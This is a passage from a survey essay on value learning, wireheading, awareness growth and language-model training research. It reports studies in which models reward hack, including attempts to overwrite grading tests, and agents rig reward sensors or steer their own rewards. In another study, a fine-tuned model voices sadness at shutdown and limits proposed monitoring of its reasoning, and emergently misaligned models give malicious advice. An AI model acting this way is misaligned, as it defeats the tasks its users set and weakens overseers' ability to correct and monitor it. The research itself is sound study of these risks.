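Their proposed remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with an envelope, which works much like the servant's sealed letter. If the designers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect what was written then. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. But they could instead tell it to maximize what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if they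 had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what it should want.

To apply the idea in general, the designers choose a default policy. In each environment, they ask which histories the default policy would have produced and which reward functions the original process would have selected after them:

P(R given μ) = Σ P(h given the default policy and μ) P(R given h).

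The right side doesn't mention what the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of twelve squares. The agent starts with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, its father one square west and its mother two squares east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per move. A standard agent adopts the reward function named by the first parent it meets, and until then gives the two equal weight. A counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east, which would take it to its mother, so it treats the reward function she would name as the right one. The experimenters also judged both agents by the mother's answer.

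| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents end up at the money. The counterfactual agent goes straight there, but the standard agent walks to its mother and back to hear an answer that was already certain, because its reward function can change only when it hears the answer. The detour reduces its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions.

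When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. The money still counts for half of 10 until the agent asks, so the agent goes north and credits itself with 4.9. But it has earned −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given it. In the third case, it asks its father because he is closer, and it does badly when the parents disagree. The two agents perform equally well only when the parents always agree and the original process is already uninfluenceable.

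The experimenters programmed in the rules by which an answer changes the reward function, so these results illustrate the theory and don't show how often larger systems would behave this way. They also acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one has to be right from the start, and someone has to define in advance what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This brings back much of the need to get everything right beforehand, which learning was supposed to remove.

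### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) restricts the agent's actions instead of redefining what it learns. The paper addresses wireheading, in which an agent that seeks reward tampers with the sensor that measures it. For example, a chess program designed only to maximize reward could set its sensor to show a win after every game. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, and tries to maximize that function.

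This change alone isn't enough. Suppose the agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It has a credence of 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 that losing is worth +1, so losing has an expected value of −1/3. But it could also lose and set the sensor to report +1. If it trusts the report, it will become certain that losing was worth +1, so it expects a value of 1 from this plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent is no better than one that wants only reward. After each report, it keeps only the utility functions that are consistent with the report, so its expected utility always equals the number on the sensor.

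Their restriction allows an action only if two predictions of that number agree. One prediction uses everything the agent knows about the effects of its action, including effects on the sensor. The other uses only its credences about the true utility function. A rigged sensor is certain to report +1 after a loss, but the agent's credences give that report a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the rule, the agent's credence in each utility function stays the same on average. Losing is then worth −1/3 whatever the agent does to the sensor within the rule, so the agent stops trying to lose.

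This is the martingale condition again, but here it limits what the agent may do while still letting it learn. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't convince you there is milk inside, but seeing milk there should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The designers had to know of a few states in which the sensor was certain to be accurate, so that the two predictions would agree there. Two such states were enough in this simulation. The proofs cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending them to agents that take more actions and receive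 more rewards was left for future work.

The rule also compares only probabilities. If the agent had thought the two utility functions equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would have passed, because each report would still have had a probability of 1/2. The agent would gain nothing by installing such a sensor, but if one appeared by accident, the agent would learn the opposite of the truth.

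### Is there a fact to learn?

All these proposals assume that something fixes the right values, such as a parent's answer, a message in an envelope or a true utility function. It is less clear what could fix human values. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that people learn their values much as Everitt and Hutter's agent does, by treating the brain's reward signals as evidence. They compare values to a fictional object on a television screen. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. In their view, a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly summarizes her reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim and could be false.

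On this account, a change in someone's values differs from a change in her beliefs about them. Someone may think she would step on others to gain power, then find when the chance comes that she is too squeamish. If she would always have been too squeamish, she was wrong about her values and has now corrected the mistake. But ageing and having children can alter the signals themselves for years, and then it makes sense to say her values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a third case, a fault in the screen.

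*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a related view a mathematical form. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are also what it tries to maximize. A mouse that finds cheese after hearing a sound, for example, comes to value the sound. De Font-Reaulx separates these two roles by treating a reward signal as evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value, just as a signal from the retina is evidence of an object's distance. Basic value stays fixed while the agent's estimates of it change. His dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, compares an option's value to its weight, because a rational agent can estimate either from evidence and neither depends on what she wants.

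De Font-Reaulx shows that, under standard simplifying assumptions, an ordinary learning algorithm settles on the true values if the signals are right on average. It fails if they are systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar. More signals of the same kind would not reveal the error. He replies that people can also reason about value, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The example is inconclusive because a Humean would say that the person already wanted to be healthy and has only learned a fact about the doughnut.

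He also concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, since it would only be giving itself misleading evidence. This appears to conflict with Everitt and Hutter, whose unrestricted agent treats reward as evidence and tampers anyway. The two agents differ in what they infer from a sensor they have rigged. An agent that knows the sensor would report +1 whatever happened should keep its credences at 2/3 and 1/3, so losing on purpose is still worth −1/3. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent able to make this correction would probably not wirehead. But they doubt that designers could specify, for a complex system, how each possible state of the world distorts the signal, so they wanted a rule that doesn't depend on such a specification.

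Critics of the evidence view doubt that there is any hidden quantity to estimate. Ammann argues that realistic models treat human values as malleable. *It is not that human values are particularly stable* suggests that people decide only in retrospect which of their values were the "true" ones. For example, a survey taken before contraception arrived would have found mixed opinions, and only someone who read the answers selectively could say that people's true values had survived the change. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that it is incomplete to identify values with either the rewards of outcomes or the expected value of actions.

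Readers of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* raised several cases. A child whose friends prize dutiful work may come to find duty rewarding, but with parents who prize puzzles, she might have come to love puzzles instead. Someone who moves to a new community may share its politics a few years later. Rats that normally dislike salt start to find it rewarding when they are short of it, which could be a new value or a constant desire for a healthy balance. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this depends on which description summarizes the rewards more compactly. That test could in principle settle the rats' case, but it helps less with the child, because each of her possible lives might have a different compact summary.

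Another reader imagined a person who loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably restore the old ones as well as she could, which suggests that her values were guiding the signals rather than the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to a company that loses its main database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. They say the database is still the normal source of the information, even though the copies were the source this time.

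De Font-Reaulx tries to stay neutral about whether value exists. He imagines Kurt, who devotes his life to holiness. Psychologists could explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. But if nothing is holy, no fact makes one of Kurt's estimates more accurate than another. The convergence result describes an agent whose estimates approach a value that already exists, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that such a value exists.

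The doubt matters for steering because, if a person's values depend on the company she keeps, an assistant that can influence whom she meets can influence what she values. It is like the child who knows what each parent will say and can get the answer it wants by choosing which one to ask. The counterfactual remedy would still stop the assistant from steering her, because it needs only a fact about what she would have come to value under some default, not about what her values really are. But somebody has to choose the default. If the parents disagree, the right career is banking when the default is to ask the mother and medicine when it is to ask the father, and both versions of the process are uninfluenceable.

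## What happens to values when the agent gains new concepts?

The child who asked her parents about a career already knew that the answer would be banking or medicine, and the patient knew that her drug would either cure her or harm her. They only had to find out which. Sometimes, though, people discover a possibility they had never considered. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. The people who decided to build it were unaware of climate change, which is one of the best reasons for preferring hydropower to coal.

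Philosophers call this kind of discovery "awareness growth". An agent's awareness grows by expansion when she adds a possibility to those she already considers, and by refinement when she divides an old possibility into finer ones.

### Why the usual rule does not apply

Conditionalization can remove possibilities but cannot add any. Suppose the patient hears that the drug sometimes replaces her illness with a milder, permanent one, which she would count neither as a cure nor as harm. She had divided all her credence between cure and harm, 0.8 to 0.2, and rescaling those numbers cannot give any credence to a third outcome. Jeffrey conditionalization has the same limitation, because it only moves credence among alternatives she already recognizes.

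Her values have a similar gap. She rated a cure at +10 and harm at −10, but these ratings do not imply a value for the milder illness. An ideal agent with a basic value for every possible world would already have one, but the patient had never thought of worlds in which the milder illness occurs.

New concepts can also prevent an observer from testing whether the agent's values have changed. The test compares her preference between A and B after she learns evidence E with her earlier preference between "A and E" and "B and E". If she could not have thought of E beforehand, she had no earlier preference to compare.

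### Translating old values

Gaining new concepts could leave an artificial agent's goal undefined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose designers taught it classical physics and told it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model of the world may not include atoms at all. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and calls this situation an ontological crisis.

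Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, such as a reward signal, since the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives a probability to each state t in the old one. The value of s is then an average of old values:

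U_new(s) = Σ U_old(t) φ(t given s).

A program searches for φ, the translation that makes the two models most nearly interchangeable. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The program also runs this check in the opposite direction and compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense.

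De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the program gives the values in the third column below. The last column applies the same translation to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing one step from the right end.

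| New position | Old position it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays intact, as hoped, but this was an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the right end, and both models include that observation. With the other goal, the agent would treat the middle of the corridor as half a success. Nothing in that goal as originally defined supports the value of one half, which comes only from how well the two models' positions match for prediction.

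Averaging also prevents the agent from rating any new state above the best old one or below the worst. If it discovered a form of suffering far worse than anything in its old model, it could not rate that suffering any lower than the worst state it already knew.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and hoped it would prompt others to find better ones. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

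### Valuing events instead of worlds

The crisis might be a product of attaching values to the wrong things. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If the universe is made of quarks, an agent that cares about beauty therefore needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If the agent adopted a new theory of physics, it would need a new utility function.

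Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which doesn't require fully specified worlds. The agent assigns desirability directly to events it can think about, so events about tables and chairs are as basic as events about quarks. It doesn't have to derive the value of a good dinner from the positions of particles, and it can keep valuing dinners when its theory of physics changes.

He also argues that an agent can calculate an expected utility even when a program can't always calculate the utility of a complete future. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. To find the utility of a complete future, a program would search for the day on which the agent presses the button, and if there is no such day, the search never ends. But the agent can still have a credence that it will eventually press the button. If that credence is 0.9, its expected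 utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and it can lower this figure with each day that passes without a press.

In her review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy accepts that ontology changes are a real problem but finds the solution incomplete. She says Demski would have to explain what language the agent's propositions belong to and how the agent should update their desirabilities. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory has an updating rule for ordinary evidence, but her objection is correct where the evidence E involves a new concept, because the agent has no old desirability for "A and E" to carry over to the proposition A. This case never arises for an agent that fully satisfies the theory, because its propositions already include every finer description of every event, so it has no concepts left to gain.

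Kosoy also thinks utility functions can survive a change of ontology. An agent that cares about people could have a utility function defined over people, and use physics only to predict what will happen to them. Her own example is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values with ones that allow for imprecise probabilities. She admits it has drawbacks.

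She replies to the button argument that the agent's expectations can be impossible to compute too. Suppose the agent presses the button on day n if a randomly chosen computer program stops after n steps. Then no computer can calculate the probability that the agent will ever press it.

Demski's fuller proposal relies on logical induction, a theory in which an agent may revise its expectations however it likes as long as nobody can easily exploit them through bets. He concedes that such an agent might keep believing it will press the button tomorrow and never press it. He later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that one can value events directly without giving up computable utility functions. His case shows that an agent need not rebuild its values whenever its theory of physics changes, if its everyday concepts survive, but it doesn't cover what the agent should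 do when those concepts change too.

### Rules for growing awareness

The best-known rule for adding possibilities is reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed it, and Bradley endorsed a version in 2017. If A and B are incompatible propositions that the agent had already considered, the ratio of her credences in them should stay the same when her awareness grows:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

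where P⁺ is her credence afterwards. Bradley's reason is that she should preserve her opinions about how the old possibilities compare. If the patient gives the milder illness a credence of 0.1, she keeps cure and harm at four to one by lowering them to 0.72 and 0.18.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021) that the rule does not fully determine the new credences, and they propose a further condition to narrow them down. The rule also doesn't give the milder illness a value. If that value is v, the drug is now worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.18 × 10 + 0.1v = 5.4 + 0.1v, and the patient still has to decide what v is.

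It is doubtful that even the ratios should stay fixed. Steele and Stefánsson point out that nineteenth-century physicists had never considered the special theory of relativity. Once Einstein presented it, physicists rightly took it to bear on claims they were already comparing, so becoming aware of the theory could reasonably change their relative credences in those claims. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to different counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by arguing that philosophers need an account of how an agent should revise her list of possibilities before they can say how she should extend her credences to it. An agent who was slightly unsure of her original credences may also abandon them when she becomes aware of something new, and Schipper (2025) proposes an extension of reverse Bayesianism that allows for this.

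Steele and Stefánsson conclude that almost any change of credence can be rational when awareness grows unexpectedly, but they defend a stricter rule for agents who expect the growth. If you expect only to become more aware, with no loss of rationality or information, your present credence in a proposition should equal the credence you expect to have afterwards. Otherwise you would be ignoring a better-informed version of yourself, and a bookmaker could offer you a series of bets guaranteed to lose you money.

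In their example, you are thinking of going to the beach. You have a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect that once you identify it, your credences in sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Your expected future credence in each is 0.4, the same as now, so you follow the rule. But you are also certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because sun and cloud are equally likely now and one of them will end up three times as likely as the other.

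They apply the same idea to preferences. If you expect only to gain awareness, you should not predict that your ranking of two options will change. Suppose you now prefer the beach but predict that you would rather stay at home once you have identified the missing kind of weather. You should then be willing to pay now to stop yourself from staying at home later, which means paying to act on less information. Binding your future self can be sensible when you expect to lose information, as when the exhausted parent of a toddler has a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were.

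"Predict" here refers to the average of the possible future values. Suppose the beach is worth 5 to you and staying at home 4, and you think greater awareness is equally likely to change the beach's value to 9 or 1. You would then have an even chance of coming to prefer staying at home. This is allowed because the beach's expected future value is still 5.

A related principle gives the patient a way to choose v. According to Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, the present value of an outcome should equal the value she expects to give it once she is more aware:

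v(outcome) = Σ P(v_i) v_i(outcome),

where each v_i is a set of values she might then have. Before she hears about the milder illness, the patient may already suspect that the drug has some effect she can't name. If she thinks that she would come to value this effect at −4 or +2, with equal probability, she should value it at −1 now. With a credence of 0.1 in the effect, the drug is worth 5.3.

Steele and Stefánsson use the principle to respond to the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that decision theory cannot guide choices such as whether to have a child, because nobody knows what parenthood is like without experiencing it. They answer that a prospective parent can ask how someone with her preferences but greater awareness would value it, and can draw on earlier decisions that brought surprises. A sceptic might doubt that she could assign probabilities to these future values, and Steele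 and Stefánsson acknowledge that the principle may rarely apply. It applies only if she can compare her present and future values on one scale and expects no other personal change that would make her less enlightened.

These principles insulate values only on average, much like unriggable value learning. They exclude changes due to drugs or to experiences that transform a person's outlook, but in practice it may be hard to tell whether someone has gained a concept or become a different person. Steele and Stefánsson say there is no general way to recognize a stable change of credence when awareness grows. Nothing suggests that a stable change of values would be easier to recognize.

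### Refining options before choosing

An agent can also expand her awareness deliberately, by thinking about what her options include. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) argue that this is usually worth doing. They call it value refinement, which means dividing an option into finer ones and valuing each separately.

In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, they think they can only divide the orange or fight over it and risk getting nothing. Every gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they consider why they want it. The arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. "Divide the orange" therefore includes giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, which is better for both than the division they first had in mind.

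London and Mohseni model this in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory because its propositions can always be divided further. The agent starts with a coarse set of options and splits an option A into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". She doesn't yet know what the distinction will be, but she has credences about how she will value the two parts. Let u₁ and u₂ be their values after refinement, and q the probability of B₁ given A. A rational agent must then satisfy

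U(A) = expected value of [q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂].

Her present value for A is therefore the value she expects it to have after she has thought more carefully. She can treat a completely new option the same way, as a refinement of "something I haven't thought of".

The main theorem applies when A is the agent's best current option and she gives some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. If refinement is free, the expected value of her best option after refinement is then strictly greater than the value of A now.

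Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting at 4. She suspects there is more than one way to divide it, and that without further thought they would be equally likely to end up with either.

| What she might find | Probability | Value of one way | Value of the other way | Average | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference matters | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| The difference doesn't matter | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
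| Expected value | | | | 5 | 6.5 |

Thinking about it raises her expected value from 5 to 6.5. The extra 1.5 comes entirely from being able to pick the better way when there is one, since she did not expect dividing the orange to become better on average. If somebody else chose by tossing a coin, she would still expect only 5. The general proof uses the same fact, that the larger of two numbers is greater than a weighted average of them unless they are equal.

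The theorem therefore applies only to distinctions that the agent can act on. The patient can divide "take the drug" into "take it and be cured", worth 10, and "take it and be harmed", worth −10. The weighted average is 6, and she can't raise it to 10 by choosing to be cured. London and Mohseni allow for this by accepting a limit on how precisely an agent can control what she does. The arborist's control is also limited, because she needs the baker's agreement.

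If refinement has a cost, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain from the next step is at least as great as the cost. They also show that refinement can resolve a conflict between values that a person cannot weigh against each other. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is more honest and more compassionate than anything she had considered. This is not guaranteed, and the theorem assumes she assigns some probability to finding such an option.

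Their results about bargaining are less secure. They use Nash's solution, which selects the outcome with the greatest product of the two parties' gains, and argue that refinement raises both parties' expected gains. If the arborist cares only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, for example, both payoffs double. But the proof assumes that, under Nash's solution, adding possible outcomes never makes either party worse off, which is false in general. If two people could gain 0.75 each and a new outcome would give them 1 and 0.7, Nash's solution selects the new outcome because the product of the gains rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, but the second person gains less than before. The theorem concerns averages between parties in symmetrical positions, so it may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

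They also make a slip in describing how refinement benefits a single agent. Before stating the main theorem, they rate each option by its probability multiplied by its utility. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the probability of an act is the agent's credence that she will perform it, so this formula favours whatever she already expects to do. An act worth 10 with a credence of 0.1 would score 1, and an act worth 2 with a credence of 0.9 would score 1.8. Subtracting 2 from both utilities should not change her choice, but the scores would become 0.8 and 0, which reverses their order.

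The formula would even make refinement look harmful. If the arborist's credence that they will divide the orange is 0.8, that option scores 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppose she then discovers that one way of dividing it is worth 8 and the other 2, and her credence in each is 0.4. These options score 3.2 and 0.8, so her best score falls from 4 to 3.2, even though she can now choose something worth 8. Steele and Stefánsson use the product of credence and utility to measure how much an outcome contributes to the value of an option, and such contributions can be added (3.2 + 0.8 = 4), but the product is not a way to rank acts. London and Mohseni's theorem and its proof compare acts by utility alone, so the slip doesn't affect them.

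A footnote in the paper also overstates Bolker's theorem. In the footnote's version, the only permitted changes are to the unit and zero point of utility, together with multiplying every credence by a constant. Since the tautology must have credence 1, credences would then be unique. But Bolker's theorem also permits fractional linear transformations, like the one between the balanced and tilted descriptions of the woman and the weather.

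The difference matters because their expected-value principle averages utilities. Suppose the arborist thinks her value for dividing the orange is equally likely to become 4 or 6, averaging to her present 5. Replacing every utility U with U / (1 + 0.1U) keeps all her rankings the same. The future values become 2.86 and 3.75, which average 3.30, but her present value becomes 3.33. The principle now fails, unless one also adjusts her credences about what refinement will reveal.

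London and Mohseni say that refinement makes an agent's existing commitments more precise without transforming her preferences, but their formal conditions do not guarantee this. Suppose that the arborist has an even chance of discovering that she values the seeds at 8 and the rind at 2, or the reverse. She can then choose the part she values at 8, a gain of 3 over her present value of 5. Now suppose that there is nothing to discover. She values both parts at 5, and a hypnotist will toss a coin to decide which part to make her value at 8 and which at 2. The numbers are the same, so the theorem again gives a gain of 3. By her present values, however, the part she is made to prefer is still worth only 5, so she gains nothing.

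## Does training change a language model's beliefs and values separately?

Decision theory can describe a hypnotist's change to the arborist's values because it records her values and credences separately. A language model contains no such separate records. It is a network of billions of numerical weights that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To train it, developers compare these probabilities with the word that follows, then adjust the weights slightly to make that word more probable. They use this method, called gradient descent, to adjust the same weights whether a sentence is about the boiling point of water or an assistant refusing to help a burglar.

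Pretraining uses an enormous quantity of ordinary text, and post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the resulting model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts. No text is labeled at any stage as a lesson about the world or a lesson about what to want.

Beliefs and values might still be separable in practice. If they are, teaching a model a fact should change its choices only where the fact gives it a reason to choose differently, and teaching it a new disposition should not change its factual answers. Researchers can also give a model the test that the patient passed. They would ask the original model what would be best if E were true, train a copy to believe E, and compare the copy's choices with the original's answers.

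### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, an AI system wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers tagged these documents, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions.

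The fine-tuned model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and false facts also affected its estimates of quantities several steps removed from those facts. It kept most of the false beliefs through four rounds of argument with another model, and when told to ignore what fine-tuning had taught it. Stating a false fact in the model's instructions also changed how it did its tasks, but it often abandoned that belief when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method that trains a model to adopt the facts in its prompt. This produces stronger beliefs than plain prompting, but the model still abandons them over a long argument.

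As with the patient's blood test, the new belief in the cake example changed the choices that depended on it. After training on the less plausible claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, an agent has the same credence in the law whichever question it is asked.

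Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe could distinguish most of these falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe could distinguish, because the probe may have detected a peculiarity of the synthetic documents.

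These experiments cover only half of the test for separation, because they measured how deeply factual beliefs took hold but not whether the model's values stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that implanting normative beliefs may be different. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further problem that the model might only be playing the part of someone who lives in the fictional world. Finding out whether it holds an implanted belief is about as hard as finding out whether it holds any other belief.

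### Facts about the model itself

Beliefs and dispositions are harder to separate when the facts concern AI systems. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, or earning a high score while defeating the purpose of a task. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set Claude often reward hacked, and in the other it never did. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. The researchers trained several models on each set and then gave them tasks where they could cheat.

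| | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, "XL" test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, "XL" test model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The models' behaviour mostly matched the description, although one model in the series did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats. The second set of documents reduced cheating but slightly increased reasoning about reward. Some of those documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so the models may have learned to behave better, but with the worse motive of maximizing reward.

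A pretrained language model's belief about its own character may already be a disposition to act that way, because the model produces text by predicting it. If it is writing as Claude and has learned that Claude cheats, the accurate prediction is text in which Claude cheats. A person who reads that people like her often cheat also learns something about them, and perhaps about herself, but she can still decide not to cheat.

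Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and greatly weakened the others. But a further experiment suggests that models that behave well after post-training can still differ. After a first round of ordinary training, some models showed very little focus on reward. When Hu and colleagues then rewarded cheating, the models that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more than the others.

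Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved the intervention to the start of training by pretraining small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varying only the material about AI. The models then answered two groups of questions, thousands in total, each asking them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in an imagined situation. The synthetic documents in the training data covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

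| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the favourable text lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Its knowledge changed much less than its choices, with a score of 51% on a broad test of knowledge against 53% for the ordinary model. The separation was not perfect, however, as its average over seven tests fell by about four points. Less predictably, the model trained on unfavourable text also behaved better than the ordinary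 model after post-training, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

These two-option questions tested models far less capable than the leading ones, and measured what the models said they would choose rather than how they would act. The documents also explained why the AI characters acted that way, so they taught something closer to a way of making decisions than to a bare fact.

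### Claiming to be conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still identifying itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned. The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, said it wanted lasting memory, and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When it was asked to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It remained cooperative. Two other models changed in the same directions, but less strongly.

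This looks like new values arising from a new belief, but a reader of the study suggested that the model already had these values. He asked GPT-4.1, before fine-tuning, how good or bad various things would be for a conscious AI. It rated lasting memory at +3 and the deletion of the AI's weights at −4. Across the 20 questions, its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the fine-tuned model's preferences. If he is right, GPT-4.1 already held views about how people should treat conscious AIs, and training only made it believe that it was conscious.

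The comparison is a rough version of the patient's test, and GPT-4.1 comes close to passing. But the reader used one prompt and one answer, and a correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 59% of the variation. For example, the original model rated a physical body at +2, but fine-tuning didn't clearly change how much the model wanted one. Chua and colleagues asked why the training had produced a conscious AI that was kind to people, when pretraining text contains many hostile ones. The original model's views about how to treat a conscious AI are not enough to predict how such an AI would treat others.

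### When a bad habit spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Since the code was insecure either way, the second control suggests that the effect came from the assistant's apparent attitude towards the user.

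In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did, although a reward gives the model far less to imitate than a written example does.

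Wrong advice about cars consists largely of false statements, as did Slocum and colleagues' documents about cakes, but training on the advice made one model malicious, while training on the documents gave another a false belief. The comparison is loose because the models and measurements differed, but it suggests that what a model learns from a false statement depends on who appears to be making it and why. A false statement in a textbook is information about the world, but one in an assistant's reply to someone who needs help is also information about the assistant.

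*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic researchers that supports this interpretation. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that emergent misalignment could also arise under realistic conditions. Standard training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. The broader misalignment disappeared when documents taught the model not to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour. What the model had learned about the meaning of reward hacking therefore affected how far its misbehaviour spread.

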